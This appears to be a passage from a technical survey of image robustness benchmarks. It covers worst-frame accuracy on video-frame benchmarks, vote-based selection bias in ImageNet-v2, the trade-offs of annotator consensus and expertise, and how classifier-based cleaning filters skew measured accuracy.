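Shankar and colleagues report two accuracies for each model. The original accuracy is the share of anchor frames that the model gets right. The other, which they call pm-*k* for "plus or minus *k* frames", counts a set as correct only if the model is right on every accepted frame within *k* frames of the anchor:

acc(pm-*k*) = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ*ᵢ* max(*b* in *Sᵢ*) *L*(*f*(*b*), *yᵢ*)

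Here *n* is the number of anchors, *Sᵢ* is the set of accepted frames around anchor *i*, *yᵢ* is its label and *f*(*b*) is the model's answer for frame *b*. The loss *L* is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Taking the maximum means one mistake in twenty frames makes the whole set count as wrong. The accuracy drop is the original accuracy minus this worst-frame accuracy, with *k* set to 10.

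This way of scoring magnifies the effect of annotation mistakes. Suppose that 1% of the accepted frames are invalid and scattered independently. A set of twenty frames contains no invalid frames with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so 18% of the sets contain at least one. The invalid frames could lower average accuracy over all frames by at most one point, but worst-frame accuracy by as much as 18 points.

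Real mistakes are likely to cluster, because a camera that swings away spoils several frames in a row. If the invalid frames came in groups of five, they would affect only about 4% of the sets, which is still four times their share of the frames.

False rejections can instead raise the score, because removing any neighbouring frame from a set either raises worst-frame accuracy or leaves it unchanged. A smaller drop in accuracy after review therefore does not by itself prove that the discarded frames were invalid.

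### What the review changed

Shankar and colleagues measured the effect of their review with ResNet-152, a classifier they had fine-tuned (trained further) on video frames from each collection.

| Benchmark | Review | Original accuracy | Worst-frame accuracy | Drop by subtraction | Drop as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | No | 80.3% | 64.1% | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Yes | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 | 14.4 |
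| YTBB-Robust | No | 88.1% | 78.1% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| YTBB-Robust | Yes | 92.9% | 84.7% | 8.2 | 8.9 |

The last two columns should match, but they differ for the reviewed sets. The paper's main results give 14.6 and 8.2, so those figures are probably right, although the 2021 conference version repeats the discrepancy. If so, the review reduced the drop by 1.6 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 1.8 on YTBB-Robust, rather than the published 1.8 and 1.1.

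The review raised the accuracies by 4.5 to 6.6 points, much more than it reduced the drop. A video with a wrong label usually counts as a failure on both the anchor and its neighbours, so it lowers both accuracies but adds nothing to the difference between them. A builder who cares only about the drop can therefore tolerate more wrong labels than one who also wants to report accuracy, but has to be just as careful about neighbours that look different from the anchor.

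The review's effect looks larger when counted in videos. If the unreviewed scores cover all 1,314 ImageNet-Vid videos, the drop of 16.2 points corresponds to 213 videos. After review, the drop is 14.6 points across 1,109 videos, or 162 videos. The review removed about a quarter of the apparent failures, but because it also removed 16% of the videos, the drop in points shrank by only a tenth.

On the same assumption, ResNet-152 gave the recorded label for about 56% of the anchor frames that the annotators discarded. Shankar and colleagues say that they discarded blurry anchors as well as mislabelled ones, so some of these frames were probably still recognisable. Discarding them to keep the frames clear may have removed reasonable tests of recognition.

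#### Is the remaining drop real?

Because most of the drop remains after the review, Shankar and colleagues conclude that it comes from a lack of robustness rather than significant differences between the frames. Their conclusion depends on how many invalid frames the annotators missed. Invalid frames could account for the whole 14.6-point drop if they made up just under 1% of the accepted frames, each was in a different set, and ResNet-152 failed on every one. The annotators would have left about that many if they had missed one in five of the invalid pairs around accepted anchors.

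The results of a stronger model are good evidence against such an even spread. In the 2021 version, Shankar and colleagues also tested CLIP, which was right on every accepted frame in 89.2% of the ImageNet-Vid-Robust sets. CLIP should also normally fail on a frame with the wrong label or no object in it, so probably no more than about 11% of the sets contain such frames. ResNet-152 failed on at least one frame in 29.8% of the sets, so in at least 19% of all sets it failed although CLIP recognised the object in every frame.

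Some of those failures don't count towards the drop, because ResNet-152 also got the anchor wrong. Even if every CLIP failure came from an invalid frame, and all of them fell among the sets that make up ResNet-152's drop, nearly 4 of the 14.6 points would still be fragility. The true figure is probably much higher, since CLIP surely makes mistakes of its own. However, CLIP's success shows only that the object is recognisable, not that two frames look alike, which only the annotators checked.

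Shankar and colleagues also considered whether video compression could be responsible, since it leaves small flaws that a reviewer might overlook. They tested classifiers trained to cope with noise, blur or heavy compression, and found typical drops of 15.6 and 16.6 points on the two benchmarks, no smaller than for ordinary classifiers. They then excluded one type of compressed frame at a time. Excluding "p-frames", which store only changes from earlier frames, reduced ResNet-152's drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust from 14.6 to 10.2 points. But only 415 of the 1,109 anchors remained in that test, and their sets presumably had fewer frames for the classifier to get wrong, which would reduce the drop whether or not compression was responsible. Compression may contribute, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause.

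The failures also occur across many subjects. ResNet-152's median drop across the classes of ImageNet-Vid-Robust was 14.0 points, close to its overall drop, although lions and monkeys were particularly difficult. After review, frames further from the anchor still caused more errors, even though the review had reduced errors most at those distances. Some of the decline with distance that Gu and colleagues found is therefore probably genuine rather than a result of objects leaving the picture.

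The comparison with and without review covers only one model on each benchmark, so it can't show whether the review changed any rankings. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the review changed the drop in accuracy by 1.6 points, which is small for a benchmark of this size. The 95% confidence interval for each accuracy is about five points wide, although the comparison is more precise than those intervals suggest because most of the videos are the same before and after review.

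#### The bias that the review was meant to avoid

In the 2019 version, Shankar and colleagues also mention the selection bias of neural-network filters as a reason for using people, but they did not measure that bias, and the 2021 version omits the remark. To measure it, they would have had to run an automatic filter over the same 71,660 pairs and compare the models' scores on the frames it kept and the frames people kept. Their comparison of reviewed and unreviewed frames shows that human review was better than no review on these videos, but not whether a filter model would have done worse than people.

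### Why an earlier study found a smaller drop

Gu and colleagues had already used YouTube-BB without a human review and found a much smaller effect. According to Shankar and colleagues, the best classifiers in that study lost about 3% of their accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. Shankar and colleagues' best fine-tuned classifier lost 8.2 points on YTBB-Robust, and ResNet-50, a smaller classifier trained only on ImageNet, lost 13.2.

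The earlier study's lack of human review is a poor explanation for the difference. Shankar and colleagues' drop was larger without review, at 10.0 points, so any invalid frames in the earlier study should have made its drop larger too.

Shankar and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the metric. Gu and colleagues score each neighbouring frame separately, whereas worst-frame accuracy counts a video as wrong if the model fails on any of its frames. Suppose a model is tested on 100 videos with 20 neighbours each, and it gets every anchor right but fails on 60 neighbours, or 3%. It scores 97% on Gu and colleagues' measure, averaged over distances, regardless of which videos contain the failures. Its worst-frame accuracy is also 97% if the failures are all in three videos, but 40% if they are in 60 different videos.

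The two results are therefore compatible. If the models in the two studies behave similarly, a 3% loss per frame and a worst-frame drop of about 8 points suggest that most failures occur in the same few videos.

Another reason for the larger drop is that the worst frame can differ between models. Shankar and colleagues also scored every model on the same frame from each set, the neighbour that the most models got wrong. The drop was smaller but still substantial.

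Which measure is more useful depends on what the classifier is for. Software that labels recorded videos can smooth its answers over many frames, so an occasional mistake matters little. Smoothing is less effective in a system that has to respond immediately, and it adds a delay. For a self-driving car, the chance of any mistake within a fraction of a second is more relevant. Gu and colleagues' measure is easier to defend when nobody has reviewed the frames, because a few invalid frames can change it only slightly.

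The studies also disagree on whether artificial changes can replace video frames and so avoid the need for review. Gu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between robustness to changes in colour saturation and robustness to video frames across 24 trained models. They recommend colour changes as a substitute when no suitable video is available. But Taori and colleagues found only weak correlations, from 0.1 to 0.5, between common measures of synthetic robustness and robustness on the two reviewed benchmarks. They also examined a model trained to handle changes in saturation. It lost only 1 point under such changes, compared with 12 for an ordinary model, but lost 18 points on video frames.

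A likely explanation is that Gu and colleagues' more accurate models were better at both tasks, so the two kinds of robustness rose together. Training a model specifically for colour changes improves its robustness to them but not the other kind. A colour test might therefore rank ordinary models correctly but give a misleading result for any model trained that way.

### How later models score

| Model | ImageNet-Vid-Robust: original | Worst frame | YTBB-Robust: original | Worst frame |
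|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 67.5% | 52.5% | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video frames | 84.8% | 70.2% | 92.9% | 84.7% |
| CLIP, no further training | 95.3% | 89.2% | 95.2% | 88.5% |

All of these scores come from Shankar and colleagues. Their abstract gives median drops of 16 and 10 points across all the models they tested in 2019, but the medians of the full lists of results are about 17 and 15. CLIP, with drops of 6.1 and 6.7 points, was much more robust than any other model in the 2021 version.

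A small drop alone can be misleading. In one experiment, they fine-tuned ResNet-50 to do well on the worst frame near each training frame. The drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust shrank to 6.4 points, nearly as small as CLIP's, but only because the model's accuracy on the anchors had fallen to 36.2%. Its accuracy on the worst frames was 29.8%.

Many later researchers have used the benchmarks without measuring the drop. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) reports accuracy only on the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) also reports only anchor-frame accuracy, for both benchmarks, with CLIP scoring 95.9% and 95.8%. These results benefit from the annotators' checks of the anchors but don't use the similarity judgments, which were most of their work. *Self-Supervised Learning of Video-Induced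 Visual Invariances* (2019) does report the drop, for a model trained on both videos and still pictures. The drop was slightly smaller than for a comparable model trained only on still pictures, but the difference was within the margin of error.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reports the most recent of these scores on both benchmarks. Each score is the average of the original and worst-frame accuracy, which hides the drop between them, since 90% and 70% give the same average as 80% and 80%. A mid-sized version of CLIP averages 80.3% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 64.1% on YTBB-Robust. An ImageNet-trained classifier of the same design scores slightly higher, at 81.8% and 64.8%. The larger CLIP that Shankar and colleagues tested would average about 92% on both.

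The size of the model probably explains only part of that gap. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, notes that the classes in both video collections are broader than ImageNet's. CLIP can choose directly among the broad names if researchers supply them, whereas an ImageNet classifier has to pick one of 1,000 narrow classes, which researchers then map to a broad one. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, CLIP's accuracy on the YTBB-Robust anchors fell from 95.8% to 66.5% after its final layer was fine-tuned. Much of that fall may be due to a change in how the model has to answer. If Wang, Jia and colleagues had CLIP choose among ImageNet's classes, that would explain why their YTBB-Robust scores are so low. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the models chose from the same list of names.

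Wang, Jia and colleagues also found that CLIP's training data overlap with some of the natural-image benchmarks in their study, and suggest that the overlap accounts for part of CLIP's apparent robustness. Human review cannot prevent this, because a valid frame can still resemble something the model saw in training.

None of these scores covers the general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026. Newer work on related changes suggests that vision models still have this weakness. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of ordinary edit, such as compression and changes in brightness. The models' internal descriptions of a picture were generally not robust to the edits, and accuracy fell on tasks that used those descriptions. But those edits are artificial, so the results don't show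 how the same models would do on neighbouring video frames.

Measuring a stronger model's robustness also takes a cleaner benchmark. Invalid frames would have to make up almost 1% of ImageNet-Vid-Robust to explain ResNet-152's drop, but about 0.3% could explain all of CLIP's, again assuming that each was in a different set and made the model fail. The original review is not precise enough to rule that out. To find out how much of CLIP's remaining drop is due to fragility, annotators would have to recheck the frames it gets wrong, along with a sample of those it gets right so that they don't correct only the benchmark errors that lower its score.

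## Errors that human annotators introduce

Human judgment sets the standard for a robustness benchmark, but each annotator's answer is a noisy measurement of it. People misclick, get tired, or can't tell two breeds of terrier apart. Builders usually collect several votes on each picture and keep the pictures with enough votes in favour, which averages out some of the mistakes. However, selecting by votes also creates biases, because it lets in some doubtful pictures that got enough votes by chance and excludes some valid ones that are hard to recognise.

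Researchers have studied the first problem most closely in ImageNet-v2, Recht and colleagues' replica of the ImageNet test set. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the replica than on the original, and much of that drop seems to come from how Recht and colleagues used their annotators' votes.

### How votes shaped ImageNet-v2

Recht and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures with the name and definition of one class, and selected every picture that showed it. At least ten workers judged each picture, and its selection frequency is the share of them who selected it. The grids also included some original ImageNet pictures, so selection frequencies could be calculated for the old test set.

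The builders then matched the new set to the old one by selection frequency, aiming to make the new pictures as easy to recognise as the old ones. The new set has ten pictures per class, so if 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, they would draw four new goldfish pictures from the candidates in that range.

They also built two other sets from the same candidate pool, to see how much selection frequency matters:

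| Rule for choosing ten pictures per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original pictures (ImageNet-v2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take pictures at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the most often selected pictures | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Recht and colleagues checked all three sets by hand and removed incorrect pictures, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain the differences. The choice of rule changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest modern networks in their study. They suspected that some small variation in the annotation process had caused the main drop, but did not identify it.

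### Why some pictures pass by luck

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a likely cause in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* and explained it with two piles of coins. One pile holds rigged coins that always land heads, and the other holds fair coins. Someone who wants fair coins that match the rigged ones flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time. About one fair coin in 1,024 will do so. Its record is identical to a rigged coin's, but it will still land heads only half the time on new flips, which are the only way to reveal the difference.

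ImageNet's pictures had already been screened, whereas the candidates for the new set came straight from a photo website and probably included many that few people would accept. If eight of ten workers select a candidate, there is a good chance that it is a mediocre picture that got extra votes by chance. This is less likely for an ImageNet picture with the same vote. Matching the two by their votes therefore makes the new set harder to recognise than the old one, even if the votes themselves are unbiased.

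Engstrom and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model. Each picture has a true selection frequency, the share of all possible annotators who would select it. In the raw pool, these frequencies follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. In the original test set they follow a similar curve with α + 1 in place of α, which puts more pictures at the high end. If *n* annotators judge each picture and the builder matches on their votes, the result is a mixture:

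selected set = *n*/(*n* + α + β) × intended distribution + (α + β)/(*n* + α + β) × raw pool

With α = β = 2 and ten annotators, 71% of the weight (10/14) falls on the intended distribution and the other 29% on the distribution of the unscreened pool. Forty annotators raise the intended distribution's share to 91%, and 76 raise it to 95%.

In this example, the true selection frequencies average 60% in the intended distribution and 50% in the raw pool. The set chosen with ten annotators has a true average of about 57%, but the votes the builder used to choose it average 60%, so the match looks perfect to the builder. These figures only illustrate the effect, because real pictures don't follow such simple curves.

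Besides collecting more votes, a builder can start from a better pool. Engstrom and colleagues tried this with the original votes. They first discarded candidates that fewer than two of four workers had selected, then did the matching with five other votes per picture. The resulting set had nearly the same measured selection frequency as one drawn from the unfiltered pool, but models scored about 3 points higher on it. A first pass with only a few votes per picture removes many of the poor pictures that could otherwise be selected by chance, as long as the second pass uses different votes.

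### Measuring again with fresh annotators

Engstrom and colleagues then showed all of ImageNet-v2 and part of the original test set to new workers, with 40 judging each picture. The grids mixed pictures from both sets, and the workers could not tell which set a picture came from.

| Votes | Original ImageNet | ImageNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| About ten per picture, also used for selection | 71% | 73% |
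| Forty new votes per picture | 85.2% | 80.7% |

The new set went from 2 points ahead to 4.5 points behind. Both averages rose, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more, filled the grids with better pictures and accepted only workers with an approval rate above 95% on past tasks. These changes should have affected both sets about equally.

They also found the bias in the original votes, where none of these changes could have caused it. They repeated the matching with five votes per candidate and held back the rest. The chosen pictures averaged 71% on the votes used to choose them but 69% on those held back. Using five votes instead of ten also widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points, as the model predicts.

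A builder can run the same check before releasing a benchmark by having some annotators choose the pictures and others measure the result. This requires a record of each annotator's votes, and publishing that record lets other people find mistakes. The ImageNet-v2 votes also showed that 5.6% of the annotator-and-picture pairs were not unique, because some annotators had judged the same picture more than once.

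Engstrom and colleagues estimated how much of the accuracy drop came from the bias by reweighting ImageNet-v2 to match the selection frequencies of the original pictures. Using the 40 new votes directly reduced the average drop from 11.7 ± 1.0 to 5.7 points, but this corrects too little because even 40 votes are noisy. The jackknife, a standard adjustment that recalculates the result with one annotator left out at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A fuller statistical model of the noise gave their final estimate of 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

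Engstrom and colleagues' final figure depends on the curves they chose for the model, although they report that it changes little when they make the curves more or less flexible. The figure also doesn't account for differences between workers, some of whom select pictures more readily than others. The researchers think that including these differences would probably explain more of the drop.

The correction also weakens the conclusion that better models lose less accuracy on the new test set. Recht and colleagues had found that each point of accuracy gained on the old set brought more than a point on the new one. Engstrom and colleagues' estimate of that gain fell from 1.13 points to 1.01 ± 0.09 after correction, which is consistent with all models losing about the same amount. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023), which compares ImageNet with a larger web collection, mentions the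 problem and avoids relying on any specific threshold.

### Are the remaining errors the models' fault?

The models still get these pictures wrong after the correction, but the explanation changes because most of their loss is now associated with pictures that crowdworkers were also less willing to select. Whether those failures should count against a model depends on whether a careful person can recognise the pictures.

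*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) compared people and models on ImageNet and ImageNet-v2. The research team included all four creators of ImageNet-v2. Five of the researchers trained themselves on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and then labelled 1,000 pictures from each set, with any valid label counting as correct. Each person's scores on the two sets were within one point of each other, while the models lost 5 to 8 points. One person scored 95.7% on ImageNet and 94.8% on ImageNet-v2, while one model fell from 95.5% to 89.6%.

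Three of the five people had seen the pictures at least six months earlier, when they reviewed the labels. The person in this comparison and the fifth person had not, and the fifth person's accuracy also fell by less than a point.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues do not discuss Engstrom and colleagues' correction, but the two results are compatible. A crowdworker scanning 48 pictures for a few cents may miss a chair seen from an odd angle. The trained labellers could study each picture for as long as they liked and compare it with 100 examples of each class. ImageNet-v2 is therefore harder than ImageNet for someone working quickly, but not noticeably so for someone working carefully. It is not the exact replica of ImageNet that its builders wanted, but it is still a useful robustness test, and Taori and colleagues use it as one.

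Another explanation for the drop is that ImageNet-v2 contains more pictures with several valid labels, while the usual score accepts only one. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) argues that this contributes to the drop, and Anzaku (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, notes that earlier researchers had suggested it. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues found a smaller drop when they accepted any valid label, which fits this explanation. But it probably overlaps with selection frequency, because a worker may well skip a picture in which the labelled object is one of many. Its contribution therefore cannot simply be added to the 8.1 points that Engstrom and colleagues attribute to selection frequency.

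### Valid pictures that consensus removes

Requiring annotators to agree can also make a benchmark too easy. Suppose a builder keeps a picture if at least seven of ten annotators accept it. A valid picture that 90% of people would accept passes 99% of the time, but one that only 60% would accept at a glance passes 38% of the time. With 40 annotators and the same 70% rule, the harder picture passes about 13% of the time. Adding annotators means fewer pictures pass by chance, but it also excludes more hard valid pictures.

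In *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023), Mayo, Cummings and colleagues at MIT measured how many hard pictures existing benchmarks contain. They used 2,500 pictures from ImageNet and 2,500 from ObjectNet, a collection of photos people took of household objects in their own homes. They showed each picture for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds, followed immediately by a scrambled image to stop people from processing the picture further. Participants then chose among 50 classes, with no time limit.

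Seven people saw each picture at each duration, and nobody saw the same picture twice. After removing faulty items, the researchers had 200,382 answers from 2,647 online workers on 4,771 pictures. They defined a picture's difficulty as the shortest duration at which most people recognised it.

The ImageNet and ObjectNet pictures were mostly easy, and the easy ones accounted for slightly under 90% of a typical benchmark score. Models did much worse on the rest. ResNet-50 got 94.4% of the ImageNet pictures right when people needed only 17 milliseconds to recognize them, but 64.7% when people needed the full 10 seconds. On ObjectNet, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 27.0%. A benchmark with few hard pictures therefore hides much of the difference between models and people.

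Mayo and colleagues warn that any quick process based on consensus is likely to be heavily biased against hard pictures. They did not test this, and their results don't show that consensus is the reason hard pictures are scarce. Most photographs may simply be easy, and the researchers chose ObjectNet pictures in which the object was clear after cropping. The three sets that Recht and colleagues built from one candidate pool are better evidence of this bias. As the required selection frequency rose, a large drop in accuracy turned into a small gain.

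The remedy is to give annotators more time with doubtful pictures. When Mayo and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 12 people, accuracy with 10 seconds of viewing was nearly 100%, about 10 percentage points higher than online. They attributed the difference to distraction. Benchmark builders can send pictures that annotators disagree on to a careful reviewer, who may find that the label is right and the picture is just hard to recognize.

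Extra votes are most useful near the threshold. If six of ten annotators accept a picture, its true selection frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. If 24 of 40 accept it, the range narrows to between 45% and 74%. A picture that all ten accept is unlikely to fall below the threshold, so more votes on it would add little. The builder should still confirm the final set with fresh annotators, because the extra votes were used to select it.

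### Disagreement over ambiguous pictures

Some images have no single correct label, and giving annotators more time would not change that. A photograph of a beach may show either a lakeshore or a seashore. An elephant with tusks belongs to both "African elephant" and "tusker", which are separate ImageNet classes.

The share of pictures found to have more than one correct label depends on the rules for reviewing them. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues found more than one on 18.2% of the ImageNet pictures they reviewed, while Volkov and colleagues found several on 33.3%. One likely reason for the gap is that the first team judged only labels that at least one of 72 models had predicted, whereas the second marked every object that a viewer would notice straight away.

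Even careful projects disagree about which labels are wrong. Guo compared the labels of Volkov and colleagues with those of *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), an earlier relabelling by crowdworkers. About 11.1% of ImageNet's original labels are wrong according to Volkov and colleagues, and 15.7% are wrong according to the earlier project. For 86% of the pictures, the two projects agree on whether the original label is right. If all three figures describe the same pictures, only about 6% of the original labels are wrong according to both projects. A benchmark's error rate therefore depends partly on whose labels the researcher treats as correct.

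Annotators need a way to express doubt. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, five people judged each set of proposed labels and were told to answer "yes" or "no" only if they were 95% sure, and "maybe" otherwise. If a picture has two defensible labels, the benchmark builder can accept both instead of discarding the picture.

Publishing the vote counts lets other researchers apply their own threshold, or score models separately on pictures where annotators agree and pictures where they disagree. CIFAR-10H provides about 50 votes on each picture in the CIFAR-10 test set. According to Guo, the most common answer differs from the official label on only 0.8% of these pictures. Split votes are likely to be more common in a robustness benchmark, since annotators tend to agree less often on items that survive an adversarial filter.

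### Experts and crowdworkers

Adding annotators only corrects mistakes that people make independently. One ImageNet picture labeled "Saharan horned viper" actually showed a sidewinder, which looks almost identical to a non-expert. Volkov and colleagues confirmed the species by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Asking a hundred crowdworkers would probably not have helped. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier evidence that, for such closely related categories, one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowdworkers' labels.

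Expertise matters less for ordinary objects. The five trained labellers in Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues' experiment scored between about 97% and 99.8% on pictures of objects. Of the ten pictures that all five got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. The team had consulted an experienced dog-show judge about the hardest breeds. A benchmark builder could likewise pay specialists only for classes that are hard to tell apart.

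*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compares crowdworkers with experts on ImageNet pictures that software had flagged as possibly mislabelled. Reviewers saw the original label and a model's alternative, and could choose either, both or neither. The two groups mostly agreed, but when the experts decided that neither label fitted, crowdworkers often chose the model's suggestion. The experts averaged 67 seconds per picture. At the rates Engstrom and colleagues paid, 40 crowd votes cost less than 20 cents per picture.

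Control items, whose correct answers the builder already knows, can expose careless workers. Engstrom and colleagues put six pictures that did not belong to the class into every grid, three of them from a closely related class. They marked a grid as suspect if the worker selected more than one of these, or fewer than six pictures in total, and dropped workers with too many suspect grids. Dropping them removed 10% of the votes but widened the gap between the two sets only from 4.5 to 4.6 points.

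Screening workers beforehand may have left little for the controls to catch. Engstrom and colleagues cite a study in which 33.9% of unscreened workers failed an attention test, compared with 2.6% of workers whose earlier work had a high approval rate. In the unscreened group, 16.4% said they had suffered a fatal heart attack.

Trained staff still need supervision. Volkov and colleagues expected good instructions and regular contact to be enough for the seven annotators they employed, but the annotators' questions and the control sets kept revealing cases that the instructions didn't cover, and the team had to revise the rules partway through. The annotators all had European backgrounds and were unfamiliar with some classes, such as the abaya, a robe worn in parts of the Middle East. Discussion helps a small team apply the same rules, and the four experts who reviewed the video frames also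 relied on it, but it won't correct a gap in knowledge that the whole team shares.

### Annotators who use AI

A crowdworker can now give an image to a general-purpose AI model and copy its answer. The benchmark's builder then pays for human review but gets an unknown model's judgment. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens when people screen images. It can't have affected the votes used to build ImageNet-v2, which were collected before chatbots could read images.

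Recent relabelling projects have shown model predictions to annotators. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), the annotation tool displayed a model's top 20 predictions beside each picture. This prevented many omissions, because nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, but it could also bias the labels. Volkov and colleagues likewise acknowledge that predictions may influence their annotators. They describe a case study of difficult pictures on which annotators had disagreed with OpenAI's GPT-4o. After seeing the model's answer, annotators adopted it or added it to their own in about half the cases. Many of these changes were probably corrections, but some may have been deference to the model.

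Workers' hidden use of a model would be worse for a robustness benchmark, because it would bring a filter model's blind spots into the human review. The votes would also stop being independent, since ten workers who consult the same model give the builder one opinion that looks like unanimous agreement.

Ordinary control items won't catch workers who use a model to answer, because a good model gets these items right. A better control is a picture that people find easy and current models get wrong. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues found 27 pictures that all 72 of their models misclassified, and at least one of the five people in the study got 25 of them right. A worker who keeps giving the models' wrong answer to such pictures is probably using a model. The builder would have to replace these controls as models improve.

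Showing each picture only briefly, as Mayo and colleagues did, would make it harder for annotators to consult a model but would also penalise hard pictures. Supervising annotators is safer for those pictures. If the builder wants to offer model suggestions, annotators can record their own answers before seeing them, so that the model doesn't influence the votes.

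## What happens when a classifier removes the doubtful items

A cleaning filter replaces the annotators' votes with a model's output. In the simplest version, the builder runs a classifier on the candidate pictures and discards every picture whose predicted label differs from the recorded one. Other filters score how well each picture matches its label and discard those below a threshold. Both kinds also reject valid pictures that the filter model gets wrong, and these false rejections are rarely random, because different models tend to get the same pictures wrong.

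### The size of the bias

Filtering bias is easiest to work out on the valid items alone. For each one, let *E* be 1 if the evaluated model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Let *K* be 1 if the filter keeps the item and 0 if it rejects it. The model's error rate on the kept items is the share of all valid items that are both kept and wrong, divided by the share that are kept:

error on kept items = P(*E* = 1 and *K* = 1) / P(*K* = 1)

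If the model's errors had nothing to do with the filter's choices, the top of that fraction would equal P(*E* = 1) × P(*K* = 1). The covariance measures how far it departs from that product:

Cov(*E*, *K*) = P(*E* = 1 and *K* = 1) − P(*E* = 1) × P(*K* = 1)

Dividing both sides by P(*K* = 1) gives the bias:

error on kept items − error on all valid items = Cov(*E*, *K*) / P(*K* = 1)

The two error rates are equal only if being kept is uncorrelated with the evaluated model's errors, which means the filter must keep the same share of the items the model gets wrong as of the items it gets right. If the filter keeps a smaller share of the items the model gets wrong, the covariance between being kept and model error is negative, and the model's accuracy on the finished benchmark is too high.

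The same bias equals the share of valid items rejected multiplied by the difference between the model's error rates on the rejected and the kept items. A filter that rejects 5% of the valid items therefore cannot raise a score by more than 5 points. A filter that rejects 36% of them, as CLIP did with one set of generated pictures, could raise it by up to 36 points.

The formula also applies when human annotators do the filtering. Annotators who reject valid pictures because they are hard to recognise produce a negative covariance if models fail on the same pictures. This happened in the three test sets of Recht and colleagues, where models scored higher when more annotators had to accept a picture. A filter model adds a bias that can vary greatly between evaluated models, depending on how closely their mistakes resemble its own.

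### Two models with the same true accuracy

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 valid pictures and the filter model gets 200 of them wrong. Models A and B also get 200 wrong each, so both have a true error rate of 20%. Model A shares 150 of its errors with the filter model, and model B shares 60. The builder keeps the 800 pictures that the filter model gets right.

| | Errors on all 1,000 | Errors shared with the filter model | Errors on the 800 kept | Measured error rate |
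|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 150 | 50 | 6.25% |
| Model B | 200 | 60 | 140 | 17.5% |

For model A, the covariance is 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.11, and dividing by 0.8 gives a bias of −13.75 points. For model B, the covariance is 0.14 − 0.16 = −0.02, which gives a bias of −2.5 points. Model B's score is nearly right because the number of errors it shares with the filter is close to the 40 expected by chance for two unrelated models with these error rates.

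The benchmark now shows model A leading by more than 11 points when there is no difference between the models. It can also rank models in the wrong order. A third model with 100 errors, 40 of them shared with the filter model, would have a measured error rate of 7.5% and rank below model A, although it makes half as many mistakes.

When the filter model and the evaluated model have the same error rate *e*, the formula becomes very simple:

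error on kept items = *e* × (1 − *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two models' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same items. It is 0.69 for model A and 0.125 for model B, so the filter hides 69% of model A's error rate and 12.5% of model B's. Published measurements of how much models' errors overlap can therefore roughly indicate the bias a filter would cause.

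### Overlapping errors in image classifiers

Model A is not an extreme case. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers with an average accuracy of 75.6%. The two models in a typical pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. If both models have the average accuracy, they fail together on about 17% of the pictures and each fails alone on 7.5%. Removing the pictures that one model gets wrong would therefore cut the other's measured error rate from 24% to about 10%.

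A more accurate filter model limits the bias but does not remove it. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports that the weaker of two ImageNet classifiers was right where the stronger was wrong on under 9% of the pictures for every pair, and on under 5% for 76% of the pairs. A stronger filter model rejects fewer valid pictures, but weaker models fail on most of those it does reject.

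Both results overstate the overlap on valid pictures, because they count any departure from ImageNet's label as an error, and a wrong label tends to make many models fail together. For the pair described above, the correlation is about 0.6 on all pictures. If 11% of the pictures are mislabelled, as Guo found, and both models fail on all of them, the correlation on the remaining pictures is about 0.34. The true figure is probably between the two, because ImageNet classifiers have learned to reproduce some of the wrong labels.

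Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured the overlap on altered pictures, which are closer to those in a robustness benchmark. Their measure, error consistency, compares the observed agreement between two classifiers with the agreement expected from their accuracies:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

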